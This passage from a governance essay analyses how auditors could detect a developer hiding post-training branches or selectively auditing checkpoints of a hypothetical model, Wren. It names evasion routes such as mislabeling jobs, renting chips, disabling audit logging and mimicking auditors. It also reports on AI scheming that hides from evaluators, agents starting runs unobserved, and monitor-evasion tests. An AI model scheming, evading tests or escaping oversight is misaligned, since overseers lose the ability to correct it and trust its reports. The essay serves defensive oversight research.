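Larkfield would be unlikely to wait a year for a branch, and using more chips to finish sooner would make the branch easier for inspectors to find. A secret branch that needed 10²³ operations would take ten days on 290 chips running at 40% of their top speed, and about 183 of those chips would make a copy. With 63 inspections in the following month, the inspectors would have an 11% chance of examining at least one of the 183. If the chips kept their hashes, the chance would rise to 76% over a year. That might deter a developer that worries about its reputation, but by then Wren could have been in use for months.

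The calculation also assumes that every chip keeps records. Companies use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way to tell that work from training. So he expects some chips would have to be exempt, and Larkfield could train its secret branches on those. The scheme is only a design, and many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. One of its unsolved problems is how to verify reinforcement learning.

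Shavit also suggests that companies could start publishing hashed transcripts of their large runs now, but he says this wouldn't show that they had trained nothing else.

### Accounting for the computing

An inspector could instead use compute accounting, which compares the total computing Larkfield did with the amount its declared runs needed. Baker and colleagues favour counting chip use over other resources because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. A company can store data and code almost anywhere, and electricity has many other uses.

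Electricity meters on the servers would show how many hours the chips were active. The inspector then estimates how many of those hours the declared runs explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed of a chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the software, so it accounts for most of the uncertainty.

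Suppose Wren's main run takes 10²⁶ operations on chips like those in the last example. At 41% utilisation, it uses 67.8 million chip-hours. An inspector who estimated 40% would expect 69.4 million. The difference of 1.7 million chip-hours is enough for 25 secret branches of 10²³ operations each.

The inspector could allow for this by assuming a higher utilisation, such as 45%. But if Larkfield was honest and achieved only 41%, it couldn't explain 6 million chip-hours, or 9% of the total.

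Baker and colleagues describe two other methods. One estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw, and the other checks whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. Both are imprecise. Meta found, for instance, that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. And a secret branch would probably draw power in much the same pattern as a declared one.

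These errors matter because a discarded post-training branch may need very little computing. If Larkfield trained ten secret branches of 10²³ operations each alongside the main run, they would add just 1% to the total. An inspector who could explain 98% of the chip-hours would have done very well but would still miss all ten, because the unexplained 2% would have room for about twenty.

Compute accounting is better suited to detecting large training runs than small branches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to check that nobody is secretly training a very large model. A data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did, let inspectors verify it, and then argue that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. An unexplained 2% of chip-hours is far too little for a second run of 10²⁶ operations,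 but Larkfield would have to explain more than 99.9% to rule out a single branch of 10²³.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not cover small uses. They focus on thousands of chips running for months, partly because a lower limit would intrude on owners with fewer chips. Another method in the survey, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, has the same gap. It groups chips so that they exchange data quickly within a group but slowly outside it, which would make a huge training run impractical. But a group of 128 chips, the size in their example, could finish one of Larkfield's branches in about 23 days if Wren fitted in its memory.

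Larkfield could also rent chips from another company. A branch would cost about $140,000 at $2 per chip per hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. A financial audit might turn up the bill, but frontier developers routinely pay much larger ones.

Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey were years from being ready when they wrote it. They add that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology.

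### Records inside the company

A branch too small for an accountant to notice still leaves traces in Larkfield's systems, but reviewers need enough access to use them. Brundage and colleagues define several levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. Some recent assessments have reached the lowest level, at which auditors can't detect undisclosed training runs. At the third level, the lead auditor works with the company for years, receives detailed logs and compute accounts, and reviews major decisions about training runs as the company makes them.

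For Wren, these records would be the most useful:

| Record | What it could reveal about a secret branch | Who controls it | How Larkfield could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, which assigns chips to tasks | When the job ran, on how many chips, and who started it | Larkfield's engineers | Label the branch as debugging, or use rented chips |
| Storage logs | That someone loaded a Wren checkpoint and later saved new files of the same size | Larkfield's engineers, or a cloud company | Copy a checkpoint to another system and start there |
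| Audit-tool logs | The hash of every model tested | Larkfield's safety team, or an outside auditor | Use a copy of the tools with logging switched off |
| Staff interviews | What engineers and managers know | The interviewees, and whoever selects them | Tell only a few people about the branch |
| Whistleblower reports | Anything an employee decides to reveal | The employee | Choose loyal staff, or frighten them |

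Storage logs may be the best place to start, because a branch always begins from an existing checkpoint. An auditor could list every job that loaded one of Wren's checkpoints and ask Larkfield to match it to a declared branch, an audit or some other purpose. The auditor could also compare records from different systems. If the scheduler shows 290 chips working for ten days but the storage logs show nothing saved, Larkfield should explain why. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend asking for clarification first, then investigating the team or data centre involved more closely.

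Larkfield keeps these records itself, so it could edit them before the auditor arrives. Sending a hash of each day's logs to an outside append-only log would expose later edits, but not entries that were false from the start. The records would therefore work well for catching careless omissions, or a team that hid its failures from the rest of the company. They would be less reliable if Larkfield's management wanted to deceive the auditor, although managers would need help from several teams to falsify them consistently. Outsiders would see the records only if a contract or a law gave them access.

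The more people who know about a secret branch, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. Large training projects involve many people. According to Baker and colleagues, the published lists of contributors have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The people who know about a violation on a company's own chips might include the researchers who worked on it, the managers who ordered it, the staff who run the computers, and anyone who falsified the records.

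Baker and colleagues propose a formal programme to make it easier for employees to report violations. The company would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Each visit would last the same amount of time, so that managers couldn't tell who had reported something. During the visit, employees would read the company's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. Any reward for reporting a violation would depend on independent confirmation.

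Interviews and whistleblower programmes could work well with a registration. An engineer who had trained one of Wren's branches might not know that Larkfield hadn't declared it, but on reading the list would notice at once that it was missing. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective, citing their long history in other fields. Baker and colleagues are less sure, since a company could limit the secret to a small, carefully chosen group. Their caution seems right for a post-training branch, which a handful of people could run.

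Employees may also not know what their company's AI agents have done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026, where "leading" means doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. An engineer at such a company could fail to declare a branch because an agent started it overnight and the engineer didn't know about it.

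Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. If nobody understands the work well enough, development of that part stops until someone does. At Larkfield, the auditors could ask why a branch began and what the engineers learned from it, but only about branches they already knew of.

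Automation could also make records more complete. Larkfield could prevent its agents from starting a branch without filing a declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might have to train their agents to report violations, though they note that people could later remove this behaviour.

### Counting audits instead of runs

Larkfield can get a false pass only from a candidate it audits, so reviewers might not need to find every branch if they could count every audit.

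An outside auditor would keep the audit tools, and Larkfield would submit checkpoints for testing. The auditor would record the hash of each checkpoint and publish the total number of audits. If Larkfield submitted twenty checkpoints, the published total would be twenty, however many branches Larkfield had trained.

Apollo Research describes two ways for outsiders to test checkpoints during training. In a client-run evaluation, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its models. In an evaluator-run evaluation, the developer lets the evaluator work with the checkpoints directly. Apollo considers evaluator-run tests more useful because evaluators can follow up on what they find. Evaluator-run tests would also make it easier to count the checkpoints tested, since in a client-run evaluation the developer has the tests and can run them on undeclared checkpoints first.

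An interpretability audit is harder to run outside the developer's control, because the auditor's tools need access to the model's internal activity. Larkfield is unlikely to send Wren's weights to another organisation. The auditor could instead use jointly secured computers like those in Shavit's scheme, which would prevent Larkfield from copying the tools and the auditor from copying the weights. No frontier developer is known to have given up control of its audits in this way.

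Larkfield might also build a substitute. Many interpretability methods are public, and developers' own researchers invented some of them. Larkfield could train a program to predict the auditor's verdicts, using the checkpoints that had passed and failed as examples. Twenty verdicts probably wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred across several models might be.

How much a substitute would help depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the official audit. Suppose Larkfield has twenty independent candidates, all unsound, and each audit misses 10% of unsound models. Larkfield tests them all in private and submits one that passes:

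| Of the unsound models that pass the private audit, share that also pass the official one | Chance that Larkfield gets a false pass from one official audit |
|---|---|
| All (an exact copy) | 88% |
| Half | 44% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 9% |

If the private audit is an exact copy of the official one, the official record would show one audit with a clean result, as if Larkfield had passed on its first try. The private audit gives Larkfield almost no advantage if its errors are independent of the official audit's.

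Private testing of this second kind would be good for everyone. Under the Alignment Forum essay's assumptions, passing the official audit as well as the private one would raise a candidate's chance of being sound from 50% to 90%. Reviewers should therefore want Larkfield to test its own models, as long as the official audit includes something Larkfield can't imitate.

The auditor could achieve this by keeping some methods secret and changing them often. Shavit recommends something similar for checking transcripts, and notes that the IAEA doesn't reveal all its methods either. But other researchers can't judge how often a secret audit makes mistakes. The auditor could commit to its methods by hash and publish them after Wren's release, but then Larkfield could copy them in time for its next model.

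### Assessing the training run itself

Counting audits would miss much of what happens between them, when engineers respond to bad results. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine post-training more broadly, in what it calls training-run assessments. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developer.

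Apollo thinks scheming may be easier to detect partway through training than at the end. A model that is only starting to scheme would probably misjudge whether people are watching, and would need to write out some of its reasoning. With more training it could become more cautious. It might also stop writing the incriminating steps, because training often penalises long answers.

In a longer version of the post, its author, from Apollo Research, estimates a chance of more than roughly 50% that scheming would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect in the final checkpoint. This is a personal judgement, and the evidence so far is indirect. For example, in one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The author suggests that the newer model may recognise these tests so easily that it doesn't need to say so.

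If the author is right, Wren's earlier checkpoints are worth auditing even if nobody suspects hidden selection, because they may show a flaw that isn't visible in the released version. The proposal includes three kinds of assessment, which require increasingly different skills and access.

Checkpoint evaluations test saved versions of the model without revealing the training data. Apollo Research says that developers could start client-run evaluations immediately, and that the evaluations needn't delay a release because they can take place during training. But evaluators would see only the checkpoints they received, so Larkfield could hide a secret branch by withholding its checkpoints.

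Data inspections cover the training examples, the practice tasks, the graders and the model's attempts. They could show whether a flaw came from one bad dataset or from slight encouragement across hundreds of tasks, which would be much harder to fix. Apollo worries that developers under pressure will be too quick to blame a single dataset. To limit the risk to trade secrets, it suggests starting with an old training run, or with just the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

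Process reviews cover the developer's decisions. Each time Larkfield started a branch or added data, it would record what it observed and how it responded, then share the log with reviewers, perhaps with some details removed. Apollo expects this to expose fewer secrets than a data inspection. The log would contain much the same information as the amendments to a registration, and reviewers could compare it with the scheduler and storage records to look for branches missing from the log.

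The case for process reviews rests on Apollo Research's argument that a series of reasonable fixes can amount to optimisation. Suppose a developer keeps making fixes until the warning signs stop, and each fix has a 30% chance of removing the flaw, a 10% chance of only hiding the signs, and a 60% chance of doing neither. After up to five fixes, the signs will have stopped in 92% of cases, but in a quarter of those the model will still have the flaw. If a fix were as likely to hide the signs as to remove the flaw, half of the apparently repaired models would still be flawed. Training on nicer-looking reasoning, Apollo's example, seems likely to make fixes hide the signs more often relative to how often they remove the flaw.

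Those percentages are invented, and the true ones are unknown. Apollo admits that the biggest problem with process reviews is that nobody yet knows which kinds of pressure are acceptable. It would like developers to report a general measure of how much pressure they applied, so that outsiders could compare them, but it expects researchers to agree on a measure only after developers begin to disclose what they do. It also notes that developers have a clear incentive to understate the amount, so outsiders would have to verify any promise to limit it. For now, reviewers with a full record of Wren's training could count the fixes that followed bad audits, but they would have no agreed limit to compare that number with.

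## What developers disclose now and what could make them register

Reviewers seldom have the full record they would need to count a developer's fixes. They usually have a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, abilities and safety tests. A card mainly describes the released model, so it mentions discarded versions only in passing.

### Which versions the system cards cover

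Most results in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 come from final snapshots, although the company tested the model continuously during post-training. The card explains its snapshots but doesn't give their number or mention abandoned branches. Readers can therefore usually tell which version a result describes, but not how many others the company tested.

Even when a company tests the weights it releases, users may get answers from a different model. Fable 5.1, the public configuration, hands some risky-looking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of whether attackers could hijack the model during coding tasks, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A registration for such a product would need to list the hash of every model that can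 answer a user.

The card also contains a good example of declared selection. To measure how well Mythos 5.1 could hide a harmful side task from a monitor, Anthropic used an automated search to find the instructions that made models stealthiest. It then tried every set of instructions on every model and published each model's highest score. Readers know that each score is the best of many attempts, and this selection makes the model look more dangerous.

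OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. If OpenAI published how many checkpoints failed such tests, and what happened to those checkpoints, reviewers would have much of what they need. OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which protects them from theft but doesn't commit the company to their contents.

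The card opens with a dated log of changes, including six entries for September 2026. One corrects results on a medical benchmark after a configuration error, and another clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. These entries resemble amendments to a registration, except that they concern the report rather than the training. The medical benchmark entry doesn't give the old figures, so a reader would need a saved copy of the earlier version to see what changed.

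Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about a page to model training and about thirty to assessing whether people could lose control of the model. A page can outline a training method, but it leaves little room to list the runs and branches and explain why Google dropped any of them.

xAI's practice has changed within a year. In September 2025, it ran all its evaluations on a "near-final" checkpoint, according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). For a later model, its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the deployed checkpoint unless stated otherwise. But the outside evaluators who tested that model's refusals had an early snapshot, so their findings apply to a different checkpoint. Outside graders have begun to notice such differences. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final rounds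 of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

Cards can also leave the decision rule unclear. In biological tests of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, no team's work scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below its higher danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had registered a decision rule, he would have known that score before the tests began.

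### The "lucky roll" dispute

Hidden selection has already come up in a public exchange about a frontier model. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist criticised the Claude 4 system card, which described running the same tests on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic had an unstated rule to continue until enough tests passed and then release that checkpoint. The released model might then be a "lucky roll" that passed those particular tests but shared the other snapshots' tendency to fail similar ones.

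Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment replied. One said the team's actual rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If a test had strongly influenced training, the team gave more weight to others, but it hadn't reserved any tests for the end. The second denied that Anthropic had iterated hard against the assessment, and stressed that it was never meant as a proof of safety. The second also accepted that repeated adaptive testing could eventually cause the same problem, though later than repeating a fixed test would.

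The first co-author also argued that testing early snapshots had made the result more convincing, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage of its development. This is a fair point, and it supports publishing the earlier results, since outsiders can be reassured in the same way only if they can see that those snapshots showed no signs of deception.

Both sides agreed on a lot. nostalgebraist suggested using some tests much less often during training, ideally only once at the end. The co-author raised the idea of letting neutral experts read the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small tests that never reached the card. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) has since included a section on how early alignment evaluations influenced training. A registration would put that information in a standard form and date it before the final result.

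### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society helped develop it. The checklist covers the quality of the report, not of the test itself.

Several of its questions cover information that a registration would also contain. A report should name the exact version of the model tested, describe the safeguards active at the time, and give the number of evaluation runs. It should also state what findings would have disproved its conclusions and whether the developer preregistered those conditions.

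An "evaluation run" here is one repetition of a test, so a developer could answer every question without revealing how many models it had trained or discarded. McCaslin and colleagues know about this kind of selection. They cite the Chatbot Arena study of private variants and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing, but their checklist has no question about it. Three more would cover much of the gap:

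- How many candidates did the developer test with this evaluation or a similar one?
- Is the tested version the released one, and if not, what changed?
- Did anyone use earlier results to change the training?

The checklist would also suit developers that can't publish their answers. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Larkfield could do the same with its list of candidates.

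Outsiders already compare system cards, so they would soon notice which companies left a standard question blank. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses transparency and verifiability in five of Anthropic's cards and in cards from OpenAI and Google.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require developers to report how many training runs they did, preserve checkpoints or list failed audits.

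New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty would reveal Wren's nineteen failures, since a failed audit that harms nobody is unlikely to count as a critical incident.

Illinois's SB 315 offers a better opportunity, because it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to do so. An auditor with access to a company's records could ask how many candidates it tested, but whether the company had to answer would depend on the scope of the audit.

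The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest to a record of testing over time. It asks companies to evaluate models at set points during development, report the evaluations and their results to the EU's AI Office, and keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years. A regulator might reasonably expect those documents to mention a failed test of an earlier checkpoint, but the AI Office couldn't check that the account was complete because the code doesn't ask for the number of candidates or the checkpoints themselves.

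California's law penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about complying with it, so a promise to register could be enforced without new legislation. If Larkfield committed in its framework to registering every candidate and disclosing every audit, keeping a branch secret could break the law. A developer has little reason to make this commitment unprompted, but an auditor or customer could ask for it.

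Any duty tied to computing power also needs a second trigger, because otherwise a developer could escape it by training a small but dangerous model just below the limit. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the AI conference demand more evidence for papers that declare a model safe. The proposal uses the thresholds in the EU and Californian laws, but also covers smaller models if the submitted paper reports tests for certain dangerous abilities.

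### Where registration falls among the assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and assume less at the higher ones.

Level 1 is the best current practice, and it lets auditors draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, auditors need more access to private information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 3 adds the years of logs and compute accounts described in the previous section. At Level 4, auditors can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to begin with pilots.

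The levels apply to whole audits, so no single document earns one. But each part of the proposal would supply evidence of roughly the following strength:

| What Larkfield provides | What an auditor must still take on trust | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| A registration alone | That Larkfield followed the plan and listed every candidate | 1 |
| A registration, plus checkpoints committed to an outside log and opened on request | That the log includes every candidate | 2 |
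| Both of these, plus job records, compute accounts and staff interviews | That managers and several teams didn't falsify the records together | 3 |
| All of these, plus evidence that would expose coordinated falsification | Very little | 4 |

The second row probably offers the largest gain for the money. Hashing and logging are cheap, already work, and would reveal switched files, late plans and unexplained entries. The third row requires a kind of access that no developer is known to have given, and even then a small branch run on rented chips could go unnoticed.

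### Reasons to refuse, and replies

A developer might refuse to register because rivals would learn about its methods from the plan. Even the number and timing of checkpoints could reveal when a model is due. Escrow with delayed publication addresses most of these concerns. Larkfield would publish only a hash and a count at first, and a redacted version of the plan some months after Wren. The escrow holder would become a target for thieves, so it should keep no weights or training data.

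Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a way to handle details that stay secret for good. They sort evidence into three tiers:

- **Public.** Anyone can rerun the test, and the claim gets full support.
- **Controlled.** Approved reviewers see the evidence in confidence, and the claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted.** Nobody outside sees it, and the authors may mention the result as context but can't use it to justify a release.

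If Larkfield showed its list of candidates to an auditor in confidence, its clean result would fall in the second tier. If it showed the list to nobody, it could still mention the result, but not as a reason to think Wren is safe. This seems fair, because a company can keep its secrets as long as it gives up the claims that depend on them.

Developers may also fear that honesty will cost them. Larkfield would have to publish nineteen failures, while a rival that kept quiet would appear to have passed at once. Registries could promise not to fine anyone for a disclosed failure and to fine heavily for a concealed one. A developer that cared only about money would then disclose if:

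cost of disclosure < chance of detection × penalty for concealment

Suppose the embarrassment would cost Larkfield $20 million in sales. If a month of chip inspections had an 11% chance of finding a secret branch, as in the earlier example, the penalty would have to exceed about $182 million. A year of inspections, with a 76% chance, would lower that to about $26 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small in either case. Reducing the embarrassment to $2 million would cut the required penalties by 90%, so it helps if reviewers treat a repaired failure as ordinary engineering.

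But a promise can only protect a developer from fines and automatic bans. A reviewer who learns of nineteen failures should still have less confidence in Wren, and customers may act on that. A registry could also promise that reviewers will read the explanations before drawing conclusions, which would protect a developer that found a faulty grader and fixed it.

Staying silent can also hurt a developer, if reviewers are suspicious of silence. In the earlier example with good and poor training processes, a model that passed on its first try was 90% likely to be sound, and a model whose number of tries was hidden was 74% likely to be. A developer that passed on its first try would therefore gain by publishing that number. Once all such developers had published, reviewers would know that every silent developer had failed at least once, and the chance that a silent developer's model was sound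 would drop to 59%. A developer with exactly one failure, whose model is 74% likely to be sound, would then gain by publishing too. Only developers with two or more failures would still be silent, and their models would be 52% likely to be sound.

Economists call this process unravelling. It could make registration spread without any law, but only if reviewers can verify the counts. Otherwise every developer could claim to have passed on its first try. Buyers would also have to notice and care when a count is missing, and few do now.

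The most awkward objection to registration is that it could push testing into unregistered work. Larkfield could call its early training "exploratory", audit dozens of models privately, and register only the recipe that passed. Research depends on exploration, so a good rule would let Larkfield explore freely but count every use of the audit's tools, and require the released model to come from a run that began after registration.

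Larkfield could afford to repeat the last stage of training, since a branch of the size discussed earlier costs about $140,000 in chip time. But the new run would still benefit from what Larkfield had learned about the audit's blind spots. Reviewers would need the total number of exploratory audits to judge how serious that was, and Larkfield would have the strongest reason to understate that number.

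### Who could require a registration

Companies could start registering voluntarily at once, but they could also stop at any time. Voluntary registration would be useful mainly for testing the forms and finding out how many amendments a real training run needs. One developer could do this at little risk for a single model, with the registration held in escrow.

Auditors could make registration a condition of their work. Medical journals did something similar when they refused to publish unregistered trials, two years before US law required registration. An auditor has less power than a group of leading journals, however, because a developer that dislikes the condition can hire someone else. It could also hire several auditors and publish only the most favorable report. If three auditors each had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that at least one would miss it would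 be 27%.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent such shopping, along with accreditation for auditors and a non-profit body to supervise them. The government would have to approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If every accredited auditor had to ask for a registration, a developer would gain nothing by switching auditors. The auditor should also publish the date each engagement began, so that there is a public record of any that are abandoned.

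Insurers could ask for a list of candidates before covering a developer. In many countries, an insurer can refuse to pay if a customer misstated an important fact when buying the policy. This could deter concealment better than a small fine, because the insurer would have a strong reason to search the records after an expensive accident. But insurers have little experience for estimating how much a hidden failure adds to the risk. They would also have no reason to ask about checkpoints if their policies excluded AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle first whether insurers may do that.

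Large buyers may be the most promising place to start. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter rules for health and defence. A hospital or defence ministry could also require the seller to disclose the number of candidates audited. It could reject a bid that lacked this information without waiting for new legislation, and review the details under a confidentiality agreement. But a developer with plenty of other customers can decline to bid.

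Only regulators could require every large developer to register, including those that auditors and buyers can't persuade. But regulators are also slower than auditors and buyers, and experience with clinical trial registration suggests that developers will often fail to register unless the duty is backed by inspections and fines. A law that defines a training run vaguely would be hard to enforce, so pilots with auditors and buyers should come first. Legislators could then adopt definitions that have already been tried in practice.

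### What an auditor should write about a gap

Until then, most auditors will work with incomplete records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit report state its scope, its level of assurance and the assumptions behind its conclusions. The conclusions should lapse when an assumption stops being true. When an audit covers one candidate among many, the most important assumption is about how that candidate was selected.

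| Gap | What the auditor should write |
|---|---|
| No registration | The clean result covers one checkpoint, and the number of others audited is unknown. |
| Registration filed after the first audit | Both dates, and a warning that the developer could have chosen the threshold after seeing results. |
| A logged checkpoint that the developer can't open | The number of such entries, each counted as a failed audit. |
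| The tested version isn't the released one | Both hashes, what changed between them, and that the result applies only to the tested version. |
| No search for undeclared runs | The count is the developer's own, and the auditor did not verify that it is complete. |

For Wren, the auditor might write: "We found no sign of a hidden goal in the released checkpoint. Larkfield's log has 36 entries. Larkfield reported audits of 20, 19 of which failed, and explained the other 16. We examined its storage logs for the period but not its use of rented computers, so we can't rule out undeclared candidates."

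Where possible, the auditor should also calculate how much the gap matters. Suppose a developer with a simpler record than Larkfield's reports one failure before its pass, and three more log entries can't be opened. In the example with good and poor processes, the model is 74% likely to be sound if those three were never audited, and 51% likely if all three failed. The auditor can publish that range and the assumptions behind it. If the range is too wide to be useful, the auditor should report only the individual test results, without an overall conclusion. Financial auditors also decline to give an opinion when a company's books are too incomplete to judge.

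The auditor should first give the developer a chance to fill the gap, because a missing file may be an honest mistake. The report should include any late explanation with its date, but keep the original finding. The auditor should also mention the gap in the summary, beside the clean result, because many readers will read only the summary.
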